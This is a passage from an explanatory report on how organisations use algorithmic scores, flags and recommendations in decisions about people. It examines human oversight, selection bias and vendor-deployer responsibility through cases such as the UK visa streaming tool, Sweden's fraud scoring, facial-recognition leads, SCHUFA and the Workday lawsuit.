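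The court also held that Uber couldn't cite trade secrets to withhold information needed to explain its algorithmic decisions, as Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports. Uber had to disclose the factors behind the dismissals and the general weight of each factor. In October 2023, the district court found that Uber had not done so for two drivers and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*, a statement from the drivers' union ADCU.

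This is stronger evidence than the figures from Poland or Spain, because Uber had a strong incentive to show the court its best examples. It is also narrower, because the ruling concerns particular dismissals and doesn't establish how Uber reviews accounts today or how Ola handled dismissals.

### Oversight as a shield

Ben Green argues against relying on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and compared them with research on how people use such tools. He first concludes that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, because they don't reliably spot bad advice from the algorithms and also override good advice.

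Green's second, more troubling conclusion is that requiring human oversight can lead officials and legislators to approve a flawed tool they would never approve on its own. If the person overseeing the tool can't correct its errors, those errors remain after officials have stopped objecting. The requirement also moves responsibility from the agency that bought the tool to the employee who uses it.

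Green proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public should then be able to examine that case before the agency adopts the tool. He does not want agencies to take people out of decisions. The obvious objection is the cost of gathering the evidence. A small job center can't afford to run experiments on its staff, but ICE could, and so could a national ministry that profiles every unemployed person in the country.

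In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the technology and the organization behind it, because the blame falls on the nearest person, even one who had little control over what the system did. Elish drew the idea from accidents including the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447, after which public accounts concentrated on the operators' errors.

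The same thing could happen with VioGén. If an officer leaves a low score unchanged and the woman is killed, the ministry can say that the officer was free to raise it. The officer can reply that the official tool rated the risk as low. That might be a good defense, so it isn't clear that the officer would be blamed, and none of the evidence from Poland, Spain or the United States shows an employee being blamed in this way. Elish's argument is best read as a reason to ask, before an error happens, who will answer for it. An organization that says its employees decide should be willing to say how much time and what information it gave them.

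### People who do overrule the software

Many American judges pay much less attention to risk scores than ICE officers do. Hausman collects figures from criminal courts. In one setting, judges overrode 12 percent of recommendations to release defendants and more than half of recommendations to detain them. The economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied a tool that recommended whether to divert offenders from prison. Judges overrode 57 percent of its recommendations for diversion and 27 percent of its recommendations against it. Hausman knows of no other setting in which decision-makers virtually never overrode a recommendation to detain.

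Stevenson found something similar in Kentucky, which in 2011 began requiring judges to consider a risk assessment when setting bail. Her *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) reports that judges changed how they set bail, but releases rose only a little, and the effect faded as judges returned to their old habits.

These studies are good evidence that a score doesn't always determine the decision. Judges have most of what the Polish clerks lacked, including secure positions, clear authority, and the chance to hear from the defendant's lawyer. A court's statement that the judge decides is often accurate.

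The scores can still influence judges. Hausman cites work by the economist Alex Albright showing that people respond strongly when an algorithm's recommendation changes, including in criminal bail decisions. A judge can reject half of a tool's recommendations and still decide many other cases differently because of it.

Judges who overrule the software don't necessarily correct its errors either. According to Hausman, a central problem in this research is that judges often set a high bond or refuse bond even when the algorithm predicts little risk, particularly when the defendant is Black. There is also evidence that algorithms can predict flight and reoffending better than people. Judges need the freedom to disagree with the software to correct its errors, but that freedom also lets them override accurate scores out of prejudice.

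Experiments can separate these effects because researchers know which advice is wrong. In the European Commission's experiment on hiring and lending, the professionals did not filter out discriminatory advice. This is a serious finding for laws that rely on human review to prevent bias, although participants in an experiment don't face a real applicant or an appeal.

Other results are more encouraging. Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2024), in *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment*, asked people to predict whether released prisoners would return to prison for a new crime. The participants included online workers, students, and professionals who use RisCanvi at work. Their predictions became more accurate with help from a machine-learning version of the tool, and the professionals generally did better than the online workers. Andrés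 Pueyo, who helped develop RisCanvi, is one of the study's five authors, but the result is plausible and fits other evidence that expertise helps.

The two experiments tested different things. Portela and colleagues measured whether people predict better with an algorithm than without one. If they do, that is a good reason to give them the tool. But a deployer that presents human review as a safeguard is claiming that reviewers catch the algorithm's mistakes. Reviewers could become more accurate on average by moving their predictions closer to the algorithm's fairly accurate scores, but they would then repeat its mistakes about violent prisoners under 30.

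## Calling the output a flag, a priority or a lead

Reviewers can correct a system's mistakes only in the cases they see, and software often chooses those cases. It picks the benefit claims a fraud investigator opens, the visa applications that get extra checks, and the face a detective shows to a witness. Organizations call these outputs flags, priorities or leads, and say that a person decides what happens next.

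Calling the output a flag, a priority or a lead implies that a person makes the decision. A person often does take the last step, but this description leaves out what the software settled earlier, such as whose payment has to wait or whom the police suspect.

### Decisions made in stages

Reuben Binns and Michael Veale analyzed this problem in *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021), an article about the GDPR's rule on "solely" automated decisions. They use the term multi-stage profiling for a process in which several steps, some automated and some manual, together affect a person. Such processes complicate the rule in five ways, which the invented retailer and benefits office can illustrate:

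- Human input can be adequate in general but missing for some people. The retailer's recruiter read 80 files and never opened the other 420.
- It is unclear which step is the decision. At the benefits office, it could be the score, the suspended payment or the caseworker's refusal.
- The rule applies only to decisions with significant effects, but that could mean possible effects or actual ones. A flag might cost any claimant their benefit, though some claimants get their money after a short delay.
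- An early automated step can rule out an outcome despite human input later. A recruiter can't interview someone whose file never reaches her.
- Concentrating on the final step distracts from the earlier ones, which determine what the final decision-maker has to choose from.

Mireille Hildebrandt, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend each other's work, thinks the last of these may be the most significant. Binns and Veale expect courts and regulators to struggle to find clear, fair and consistent interpretations in many realistic cases. The EU court's later SCHUFA ruling helps with credit scores but may not cover flags. A fraud investigator may rely completely on a flag to choose which claim to open, then ignore it when judging whether the claim is correct.

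Selection can produce unequal results even if everyone who reviews the selected cases is fair. Suppose 20,000 people claim a benefit, half from group A and half from group B, and 1,000 claims in each group contain a mistake. The software flags 800 claims from group A and 200 from group B. A quarter of the flagged claims in each group contain a mistake. The investigators find every mistake in the files they open and never accuse anyone wrongly.

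| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with a mistake | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Claims flagged | 800 | 200 |
| Flagged, mistake found, penalty | 200 | 50 |
| Flagged, no mistake, payment delayed | 600 | 150 |
| Mistakes nobody looks for | 800 | 950 |

Someone in group A who made a mistake has a 20 percent chance of a penalty, compared with 5 percent in group B. People in group A who made no mistake are also four times as likely as those in group B to wait for their money. But the investigators penalize 25 percent of the people they investigate in each group, so an audit of their work alone would find no bias.

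The office's own records would also be misleading. Of the 250 mistakes it found, 200 came from group A, and software trained on those results would learn that group A makes four times as many mistakes. The office has to investigate some claims picked at random to discover that the groups are alike.

Selecting claims to check is not wrong in itself. An office that can check only 1,000 claims has to choose them somehow, and here checking the ones the software selects finds 250 mistakes, while checking a random 1,000 would find about 100. However, members of group A bear most of the burden.

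### The UK's visa streaming tool

From 2015 to 2020, the UK Home Office used a "streaming tool" that rated visa applications green, amber or red for risk. When campaigners challenged it in court, the department replied that the tool was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them", according to Palmiotto (2024), in *When Is a Decision Automated?*

The government's independent inspector of borders and immigration had already examined how two offices used the tool, in *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* (Bolt, 2017). The tool ran each applicant through yes/no questions that drew on data about past immigration abuses, and an officer then granted or refused the visa. The table gives the results for visit visas at Croydon in January and February 2017 and the number of decisions managers expected an officer to make each day.

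| Rating | Applications | Refused | Expected decisions per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 13,560 | 3.64% | 75 |
| Amber | 3,662 | 18.92% | 35 |
| Red | 6,421 | 51.41% | 25 |

Officers refused red applications about 14 times as often as green ones, though an accurate tool that nobody looked at could produce the same gap. Officers also granted almost half of the red applications, so they were clearly not just following the color. For people applying to settle in the UK, they granted 72 percent of the red applications and only 62.5 percent of the amber ones, the reverse of what the ratings would predict. (These percentages may come from very few cases, since 62.5 percent is 5 out of 8.)

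The expected number of decisions is better evidence of the tool's role. On a seven-hour day, an officer would have between 5 and 6 minutes for a green application and about 17 for a red one. Staff also did extra checks on amber and red applications, such as verifying documents, phoning an employer or interviewing a sponsor in the UK. Staff in Croydon recalled that when someone temporarily deleted a single question from the tool, some green cases became amber and needed this additional work, although the applicants hadn't changed. Officials who examine an application more closely find more reasons to refuse it, so some of the difference in refusal rates may come from the checks themselves.

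Disagreeing with the color took more work too. Managers had to review refusals of green applications and approvals of red ones, but not decisions that matched the rating. In two months, Croydon's five managers had more than 3,600 such decisions to review. Bolt warned that the tool could become a "de facto decision-making tool". Managers told the inspectors that the rating was only an indicator of risk, but when the inspectors later disputed particular decisions, managers appeared to cite the rating as a justification.

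Bolt worried most that officers might approve green applications too readily. The campaigners, the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and Foxglove, were concerned about applicants who faced too much scrutiny. The tool used nationality as a factor, so people from countries on a suspect list received higher risk scores and more scrutiny. The campaigners argued that this was discrimination by design. The Home Office said the tool complied with equality law, but it agreed to stop using it in August 2020, before a court could hear the case.

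"Allocate" was therefore accurate but incomplete. The tool allocated files, and it also determined how much time and suspicion each one received. Palmiotto argues that legal definitions miss most real systems because software usually takes over part of a decision without replacing the official.

The department replaced it with an "interim workflow routing solution", according to the immigration law site EIN. A later review, the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration's *An inspection of visit visa operations*, also discusses a "Complexity Application Routing Solution". The official names used to refer to risk and now refer to workflow and complexity, but an applicant can't tell from them whether the sorting itself has changed.

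### The Dutch childcare benefits model

The Dutch tax authority's benefits office used a risk classification model to select applications for manual review. According to the government, an employee examined each selected application, and the office then paid the original or a corrected amount. Although the employee set the amount, the model determined who had to go through the review.

About 583,000 Dutch households receive childcare benefit. The country's data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated how the benefits office used applicants' nationality, and reported in July 2020 that including it in the model was unlawful and discriminatory. The office didn't need the information because it had less intrusive ways to do the same job. The office stopped using the model that month because the model did not meet the GDPR's requirements. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2021)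 issued a formal decision in November 2021, and the tax authority received a fine that December.

The regulator's finding about the model concerned how files were selected for review, so it did not have to show that any employee had treated a file unfairly. Fair reviews would not have made the use of nationality lawful. The government later told parliament that nationality had affected the scores through a yes/no indicator for Dutch citizenship and through the age of a person's citizen service number. The service number presumably mattered because immigrants tend to receive theirs later in life. Deleting only the citizenship field would have left this second indicator in place.

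The wider childcare benefits scandal brought down the Dutch government in 2021. Palmiotto writes that thousands of families went into debt as a result of the "racial risk assessment", and that the authorities took more than a thousand children into care. Palmiotto probably attributes too much of the harm to the model. A score could bring a family to an official's attention, but officials still had to accuse the family and demand the money back, under rules that let them do so.

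A separate Dutch case addressed whether selection alone affects people. Civil society groups sued over SyRI, a government system that combined data about residents to find possible welfare fraud. According to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025), the court held that submitting a risk report on someone affects them significantly, even though the report has no legal effect. The court took this effect into account when it ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life. It did not rule on whether SyRI made automated decisions as the GDPR defines them.

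### Sweden's fraud scores

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency used software to score parents who claimed temporary parental benefit, which replaces pay when they stay home with a sick child. The highest scores automatically led to a fraud investigation. Lighthouse Reports, a nonprofit newsroom, investigated the system with the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet. Anders Viseth, who oversees the algorithm, told reporters that being investigated is not a disadvantage because a human investigator always makes the final decision (Lighthouse Reports, 2024).

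The reporters spent three years requesting information from the agency, which refused almost everything. They eventually obtained data from ISF, the government body that supervises it. ISF had concluded in 2018 that the model did not treat people equally, a finding the agency rejected. The data covered 6,129 investigations from 2017. The model had selected 5,082 of the cases, and the agency had picked the other 1,047 at random, so the reporters could compare the two groups. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine* sets out the results:

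| Group | Compared with | Times as likely to be selected | Times as likely to be selected despite no mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Men | more than 1.5 | more than 1.7 |
| Foreign background | Swedish background | nearly 2.5 | 2.4 |
| No university degree | Degree | more than 3.3 | more than 3 |
| Income below the median | Income above it | nearly 3 | more than 3 |

If the model scored all of the roughly 978,000 people who applied that year, as Lighthouse Reports assumed, it selected only about 6 of every 1,000 women and 4 of every 1,000 men.

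The evidence of unfairness is strongest for women. In the random sample they made no more mistakes than men, and the model's flags were slightly less accurate for them. The result for people with a foreign background is more mixed. A flag was 1.2 times as likely to uncover a mistake when the person had a foreign background, so an official who cares mainly about the accuracy of flags could say that the model was harder on people with a Swedish background. But the random sample showed that the model selected people with a foreign background more often than their share of mistakes would justify. Both claims can be true, and which one matters more depends on whether one gives more weight to finding mistakes or to sparing people who made none from investigation.

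The agency did not dispute the analysis. It said that its models find more errors than random selection does, and told Computer Weekly (*Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*) that people entitled to benefits "will receive them regardless of whether their application was flagged". That may be true, but the agency did not say when they would receive them. It reported to the government that it runs most of these checks after payment, but also runs some before payment for temporary parental benefit (Försäkringskassan, 2025). The reporters describe parents who could not afford basic essentials while they waited. People under investigation did not know that an algorithm had flagged them, so they could hardly object to it.

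The investigation itself can also do harm. In October 2024, the Parliamentary Ombudsman's *The Social Insurance Agency is strongly criticised for unnecessarily making inquiries* found that investigators had breached people's privacy without justification by contacting individuals listed in a report of payments through Swish, a mobile payment app. The agency had kept no record of why it thought this necessary. The case shows what an investigation can involve, though an algorithm may have had nothing to do with it.

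Viseth's argument is hard to reconcile with the agency's own conduct. The agency designed a procedure to check whether the model selected different groups equally, which would be unnecessary if selection did no harm. When asked why it had done so, it said only that the procedure was "appropriate". The procedure was also lenient. A group passed the first test, and needed no further testing, unless its share of the people selected was double or half its share of the random sample, or differed from it by more than 30 percentage points. The reporters calculated that the model could have selected nearly four times as many women as men and still passed.

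The reporters never saw the model, so they could not explain the differences. Their data is from 2017, and the agency would not release more recent records that could have shown whether the differences had persisted.

Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry in June 2025. That September the agency replied that it had withdrawn the model just over a month earlier. IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025) closed the case in November without ruling on whether the model had been lawful, because nothing was left to inspect. As with the UK's streaming tool, the withdrawal came before a ruling that could have bound other agencies. The agency told Computer Weekly that it had stopped so it could assess whether the model complied with the EU's AI Act. It has no plans to bring the model back, partly because employers now send it data on absences, which bears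 directly on whether a parent stayed home from work, whereas the score could only estimate how likely an error was.

The Swedish National Audit Office's *Ethnic discrimination* (2026) examined efforts to prevent discrimination at seven agencies, including this one, and noted signs that it occurs in decisions about checks as well as support. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) calls risk profiling a "smokescreen" for structural discrimination, and Sweden's secrecy gives some support to the suggestion of concealment. The agency says that releasing details would help people evade detection. That argument has some merit, but it justifies withholding the model's inputs much better than it justifies withholding how often the model selected women.

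Other benefit agencies also use software to select cases. California's unemployment office, for example, has used a fraud tool. In Britain, an internal assessment of a model that vets Universal Credit payments found "statistically significant" disparities in both referrals and outcomes, Computer Weekly reports. Measuring the two separately is good practice because outcomes alone may not reveal a problem in how cases were selected.

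### A face match as an investigative lead

Police in the United States use facial recognition to identify people. An officer uploads an image, such as a frame from a shop's security camera, and the software compares it with a database of photographs and returns the most similar faces. The officer chooses one to pursue. Departments call the result an investigative lead, meaning a reason to investigate someone, not evidence that the person did anything.

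Calling a facial recognition match a lead would be accurate if officers then found independent evidence. The Washington Post obtained records from police departments in 15 states, covering more than 1,000 criminal investigations over four years. It found that police had arrested hundreds of people after the software connected them to a crime, and that many of them never knew it had been used, according to the excerpt in beSpacific's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests*.

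Police officers often left facial recognition software out of their reports. They wrote that they had identified a suspect "through investigative means", or credited a witness or another officer with the initial identification, according to Slashdot's *US Police Seldom Disclose Use of AI-Powered Facial Recognition, Investigation Finds*. The phrase "investigative means" is vague but true, whereas it is false to credit a witness with an identification that began with the software. The police department in Coral Springs, Florida, told its officers "not to document this investigative lead", according to Criminal Legal News' *Law Enforcement Obscures Use of Facial Recognition Technology*.

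In January 2025 the Post reported that at least 15 departments had arrested people based on a match, without other evidence linking them to the crime. Some officers had not checked alibis. According to Newser's *A Growing Problem* (2025), the newspaper identified eight wrongful arrests, which it considered "probably a small sample of the problem", since most departments don't have to disclose their use of the software. Eight cases cannot establish an error rate, and many of the other arrests may have been correct. But police who arrest someone based only on a match are treating the software's output as their whole case, which is far more than a lead.

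Even a case with a witness can be weaker than it looks. If the software searches 10 million photographs and wrongly matches a stranger once in a million comparisons, it will produce about 10 wrong matches, and the real offender might not be in the database. If police put one of those 10 people in a photo lineup, the witness sees someone the software picked because he resembles the offender, and may sincerely choose him. The file then seems to contain two pieces of evidence, a match and an identification, but the identification depends heavily on the match.

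#### Why police leave the match out

The best argument for leaving a match out of a police report applies only when the match leads to other evidence. Detectives follow many tips and hunches they never report, and a court examines the evidence they eventually find, not how they came to look for it. If a match leads police to a man with the stolen goods in his garage, the goods prove the case however police found him. Even then, the argument doesn't justify attributing the identification to someone else.

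Ryan Gallagher, a deputy chief in Coral Springs, said that the department would disclose the source of a lead if asked in a criminal proceeding. A defendant whose arrest report mentions only "investigative means" has no particular reason to ask, though a lawyer could ask in every case. Another police official acknowledged to the Post that officers may not always have told prosecutors about the software. The official promised to train officers to record its use in every incident report, but would let prosecutors decide what to tell defendants.

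Some states have made disclosure mandatory. A 2020 Washington State law requires agencies to tell defendants before trial that they used facial recognition on them. A 2024 Maryland law requires prosecutors to disclose its use, including the databases police searched, and requires independent evidence before a match can help justify an arrest. Both laws depend on police recording their searches, because prosecutors can't disclose matches that nobody recorded.

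#### What disappears with the record

A defendant who knows about the match can ask how clear the image was, how many other faces the software returned, and why the officer chose the defendant's. An expert could test the software on images of similar quality. The defense could also argue that the witness's identification wasn't independent. Without a record of the match, the defense doesn't know to raise any of these points and will probably attack the witness's memory in general.

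Leaving the software out of case files also prevents a later audit. To calculate how often matches are wrong, an auditor needs a list of the cases in which officers used the software and the outcome of each. If officers write only "investigative means" in the files, the auditor can't tell those cases from the others. Searches in which an officer rejected every candidate may leave no case file, so the auditor can't calculate how often officers override the software either. The department lacks the same information, so its chief may sincerely say that matches are only leads without being able to find out whether officers treat them that way.

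Sweden's secrecy was less damaging in this respect. The agency refused to release its data, but it had recorded which cases the model selected and which came from the random sample. Seven years later, outsiders could still use those labels to test the model. A police department could keep similar records by briefly logging each search, including unsuccessful ones.

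## Saying that another organization decides

When a deployer buys its system from a vendor, each usually holds only some of the records an outsider needs. Suppose one of the 420 applicants whose files the imaginary retailer never opened asks why she wasn't interviewed. The retailer replies that it uses a standard product and can't see how the product calculates scores. The vendor replies that it only supplies a score and the retailer chooses whom to interview. Both replies may be true, but the applicant still can't find anyone who can explain the rejection, or perhaps anyone legally responsible for it.

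### Who holds what

| Item | Who usually has it | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| The model (the formula and the data behind it) | Vendor | Why this person got a low score |
| The threshold and other settings | Deployer, often starting from the vendor's defaults | What a low score leads to |
| The case file | Deployer | Whether staff considered anything else |
| Outcome data, such as who repaid a loan | Deployer, and only for people it accepted | Whether the scores are any good |

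This division can hide bias from both organizations. Suppose the hiring software advances 12 percent of applicants under 40 and 10 percent of equally qualified older ones. An employer with 250 applicants in each group would see about 30 younger people and 25 older ones advance, a gap that chance could easily produce. Across 1,000 such employers, the totals would be 30,000 and 25,000, a gap that chance could not plausibly explain. Only the vendor can see results from all 1,000 employers, but it may not know the applicants' ages.

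A deployer could insist on the right to audit the vendor's model, and a vendor could ask its customers what happened to the people the model scored. But neither has a strong incentive to do so, because an organization that doesn't know about a problem can more easily deny responsibility for it.

### SCHUFA

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders scores that estimate how likely a person is to repay a loan. A lender turned down a woman known in the court papers as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. According to the EU Court of Justice's ruling in her case, *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods. It refused to say which factors it had used and how it weighted them, citing trade secrecy. It added that it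 only sent information to its business partners, and that they made the actual decisions.

The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse declined to order SCHUFA to do more. OQ appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the EU court whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision under the GDPR.

The Wiesbaden court worried that the law would have a gap if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA, having made no decision, would not owe OQ the information about automated decisions that the GDPR entitles people to. The bank might owe her that information but couldn't provide it, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The EU court agreed that this narrow reading would leave a gap and would risk letting companies circumvent the rule.

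The Court of Justice then applied the rule's three conditions. First, there has to be a decision, which the court read broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. Second, the decision has to rest solely on automated processing, which was true of the score. Third, it has to affect the person significantly. This condition was met too, because the Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led a bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The Court of Justice concluded that producing a score is an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with someone.

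Under this reasoning, the decision occurs when SCHUFA produces the score, before a bank employee looks at the application, so the employee's involvement can't make the scoring any less automated. Scoring of this kind is therefore prohibited unless a GDPR exception applies and the person has safeguards such as a right to human intervention.

Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the EU court's ruling relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders behave. The EU court did not examine any lending records itself. If another lender gives the same score only modest weight, producing the score may not count as a decision. SCHUFA's legal position therefore depends partly on what its customers do, and both SCHUFA and the lenders now have a reason to say that the score is only one factor.

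Courts and lawmakers have acted on the ruling beyond OQ's dispute, with mixed results. The EU court sent the case back to Wiesbaden to decide whether a German exemption allows this kind of scoring, according to the law firm Michalsons. Another firm, Bristows, reads the judgment in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* as extending Article 22 to service providers that generate scores. Two weeks after the judgment, Austria's highest administrative court applied it to software that estimated unemployed people's chances of finding work. The court overturned a ruling that had favored the employment service because counselors had the final say. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in February 2024 that would have set specific conditions for credit scoring, but the governing coalition collapsed before parliament passed it.

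### Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says that he applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that use Workday's recruiting software and that every company rejected him. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers. Workday replied that US employment discrimination laws don't cover it because it is a software vendor. It also argues that its customers control how they sort, review and reject applicants, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

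Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected Workday's main argument in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). At a hearing, she had asked about a hypothetical vendor whose tool secretly screened out everyone who had attended a historically Black college. Workday's lawyer acknowledged that an employer would have to know about this before anyone could bring a viable claim of intentional discrimination. She wrote that if the law didn't reach the vendor either, it appeared that nobody would be liable. Nobody would be liable for the same reason that nobody had to give an explanation in OQ's case, which is that the organization making the final decision doesn't know what the software does.

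The judge closed the gap using the statutes' definition of an employer, which includes "any agent" of an employer. She held that a vendor can be an agent if employers have delegated to it a job they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants, whether a person or a program does that job.

She also explained that if an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort people by birth date and removes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not an agent, because its product plays no part in choosing whom to hire. This distinction, like the exclusions in California's privacy rules, depends on what the software does.

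In the order, the judge accepted a legal theory and assumed that Mobley's allegations were true. One allegation was that an employer rejected him at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. The timing suggests automation, but it doesn't show that Workday's AI was responsible, because an employer's own rule, such as rejecting everyone who lacks a particular license, could also produce a rejection at that hour. The judge dismissed the claim that Workday had intended to discriminate.

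#### "Does not recommend"

Workday next denied that it recommends applicants at all, telling the court that it "does not recommend, screen out, or otherwise assess or predict" their likelihood of success in a job. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Judge Lin compared this denial with the company's other statements, including its website's advertisement of "AI- and ML-driven job recommendations". That phrase could mean recommending jobs to people, which weakens it as evidence that Workday recommends applicants.

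Workday's written answers in the lawsuit are much harder to reconcile with the denial. They describe Candidate Skills Match, a feature that compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and rates the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". A recruiter with 500 applications to review in one afternoon would very likely treat "low" as advice. Workday appeared to reason that its software makes no recommendations because it can't reject anyone unless the employer takes part in some way. The judge replied that software can take part in a decision without automatically rejecting anyone.

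Judge Lin gave preliminary approval for applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim against Workday together. Workday's lawyers had objected that employers use the software differently. She answered that the alleged harm was having to compete "on unequal footing", which would be common to the whole group however much weight each employer gave the output. A Workday spokesperson told the television station KEYT that the ruling "relies on allegations, not evidence". That was correct, because at this stage the applicants only need to make substantial allegations that they are in a similar position.

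In July 2025 the judge added features from HiredScore, a company Workday had bought the year before, to the case. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) reports that Workday could exclude a customer's applicants only by showing that the customer had received no scores or rankings, or had never used the AI features to score or screen anyone. The burden of proof is therefore on Workday, which has the records.

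Chang, a legal scholar who supports holding vendors liable, argues that a recommendation recruiters could reject but almost never do carries the same weight as an automatic rejection. But those recruiters might have made the same choices without the software. Chang is more persuasive about control. An agent normally has to be under the control of whoever it acts for. Employers can't inspect Workday's decision rules, but they can turn features off, change the settings, audit the results and overrule the software, which Chang considers enough. If Chang is right, Workday's insistence that its customers are in control helps the plaintiffs prove one of the things they need to.

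California's employment regulations from October 2025 similarly define an agent as anyone who exercises a function traditionally exercised by the employer, including when an automated system does only part of the work.

#### The case in late 2026

Workday argued in January 2026 that federal age discrimination law doesn't let job applicants sue over practices that appear neutral but hurt older people more, according to the trade publication HR Dive. In June the court refused to dismiss the discrimination claims (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). In September the plaintiffs asked to represent much larger classes of applicants, with claims about race, sex, age and disability.

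According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday opposed the larger classes on November 10 and asked the judge to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Workday said that for most of them, there was no evidence that its AI had ever scored them. Judge Lin will hear both requests on March 9, 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated or how much it influenced any employer.

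Workday also argued that applicants got the same results whether or not an employer had turned on one of the disputed features. In their declarations, the plaintiffs described applying to 112 employers that had turned one on and nearly 500 that had not, and employers in both groups either rejected them or did not respond.

This is weak evidence that the features made no difference, because rejection is the normal result of applying for a job. The plaintiffs say that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about 7.6 offers per 100 applications. Most people would therefore report rejection or silence whether or not the software scored them. The plaintiffs also joined the case because they had been unsuccessful, so their declarations can't show how often other people succeeded. A useful comparison would include all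 applicants and test whether the gap between older and younger people's success is wider at employers that use the features than at those that don't.

Mobley's own record has a similar weakness. If each of 100 applications had an independent 7.6 percent chance of an offer, the chance of getting none would be about 1 in 2,700. But his applications weren't independent, because he based them all on much the same résumé. Also, among the people who submitted 356 million applications, some would get this many rejections by bad luck. His record was a good reason to let the lawsuit proceed, but it can't establish why employers rejected him.

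The evidence about age is incomplete too. Workday says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age because the data the plaintiffs obtained doesn't include it, and that the expert declined to give an opinion on what caused the rejections. If Workday's account is accurate, the plaintiffs still lack the most important evidence for their age claim.

### Screening tenants and setting rents

SafeRent sells landlords a score for each prospective tenant. In 2021, a management company in Massachusetts turned down Mary Louis, a Black woman with a housing voucher, because of her SafeRent score. When she tried to appeal, the company told her that it "cannot override the outcome". Louis and another renter sued, arguing that the score relied on credit history and ignored that a voucher guarantees much of the rent. They said this put Black and Hispanic voucher holders at a disadvantage.

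SafeRent told the court that it wasn't responsible because landlords made the final decisions, but the landlord's agent had said it couldn't change the result. If both were right, nobody had decided to turn Louis away. In 2023 the judge allowed the central housing discrimination claims to proceed.

SafeRent settled for about $2.3 million without admitting wrongdoing, and the court approved the settlement in November 2024. For five years, the company may not give landlords scores or accept-or-decline recommendations for voucher holders unless an outside organization has validated the scores. Landlords who want SafeRent's background reports on these applicants have to read the records and judge for themselves. The settlement did not determine who was responsible for the earlier decisions.

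RealPage, another property software company, recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024 the US Justice Department and eight states sued it, alleging that it used confidential lease data from competing landlords to help them align their prices. RealPage has consistently said that landlords are free to decline its recommendations.

According to the government's complaint, RealPage's system made its price recommendations easier to accept. Landlords could turn on a setting that accepted them automatically. A property manager who wanted a different price was expected to give a business reason, and a RealPage pricing adviser could take a disagreement to the manager's superior. The UK Home Office's immigration tool puts similar pressure on officials, but the extra work of rejecting a recommendation comes from the Home Office's own procedure, whereas RealPage built it into its product and the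 service around it.

Former RealPage employees told ProPublica in 2022 that landlords adopted as many as 90 percent of the software's recommendations, while RealPage has put the figure at roughly half. Even at the lower figure, the software could play a large role in setting rents, because a recommendation can influence a landlord who doesn't accept it. For example, a landlord who would have charged $1,900 for an apartment might charge $1,980 after seeing a recommendation of $2,000. That counts as declining the recommendation, even though the software raised the rent by $80 a month.

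RealPage agreed to a proposed settlement in November 2025 without admitting wrongdoing or paying a fine. Its software may no longer use competitors' current confidential data to set rents, and any confidential data it uses to train its models must be at least 12 months old. The models can't estimate local effects for any area smaller than a state. RealPage must also remove or redesign features that limited price cuts or aligned competitors' prices, and it must accept a court-appointed monitor. The terms mainly govern how the software produces a recommendation, so they can reduce the alleged harm even if landlords accept as many recommendations as before.

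### When customers really do choose

The best argument for vendors is that their customers use the same product in different ways. Workday says that more than 11,500 organizations use its software, and that each chooses whether to turn on the disputed features and how to configure them. It adds that two companies built those features and trained them on different data. An employer that never enabled Candidate Skills Match can't have rejected anyone because of it. And if one employer reads every application while another opens only the "strong" matches, the same software has a small role at the first and a large one at the second. Holding the vendor equally responsible for both would be unfair and might let the careless employer avoid blame.

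This argument depends on customers using the choices they have. Suppose 200 landlords buy a screening product with a default minimum score of 600, and 190 of them never change it. The vendor has in effect set the threshold for most applicants, unless those landlords considered the number and agreed with it. The vendor could find out by giving its next 100 customers a default of 580. If nearly all of them keep that number too, the default is determining the threshold.

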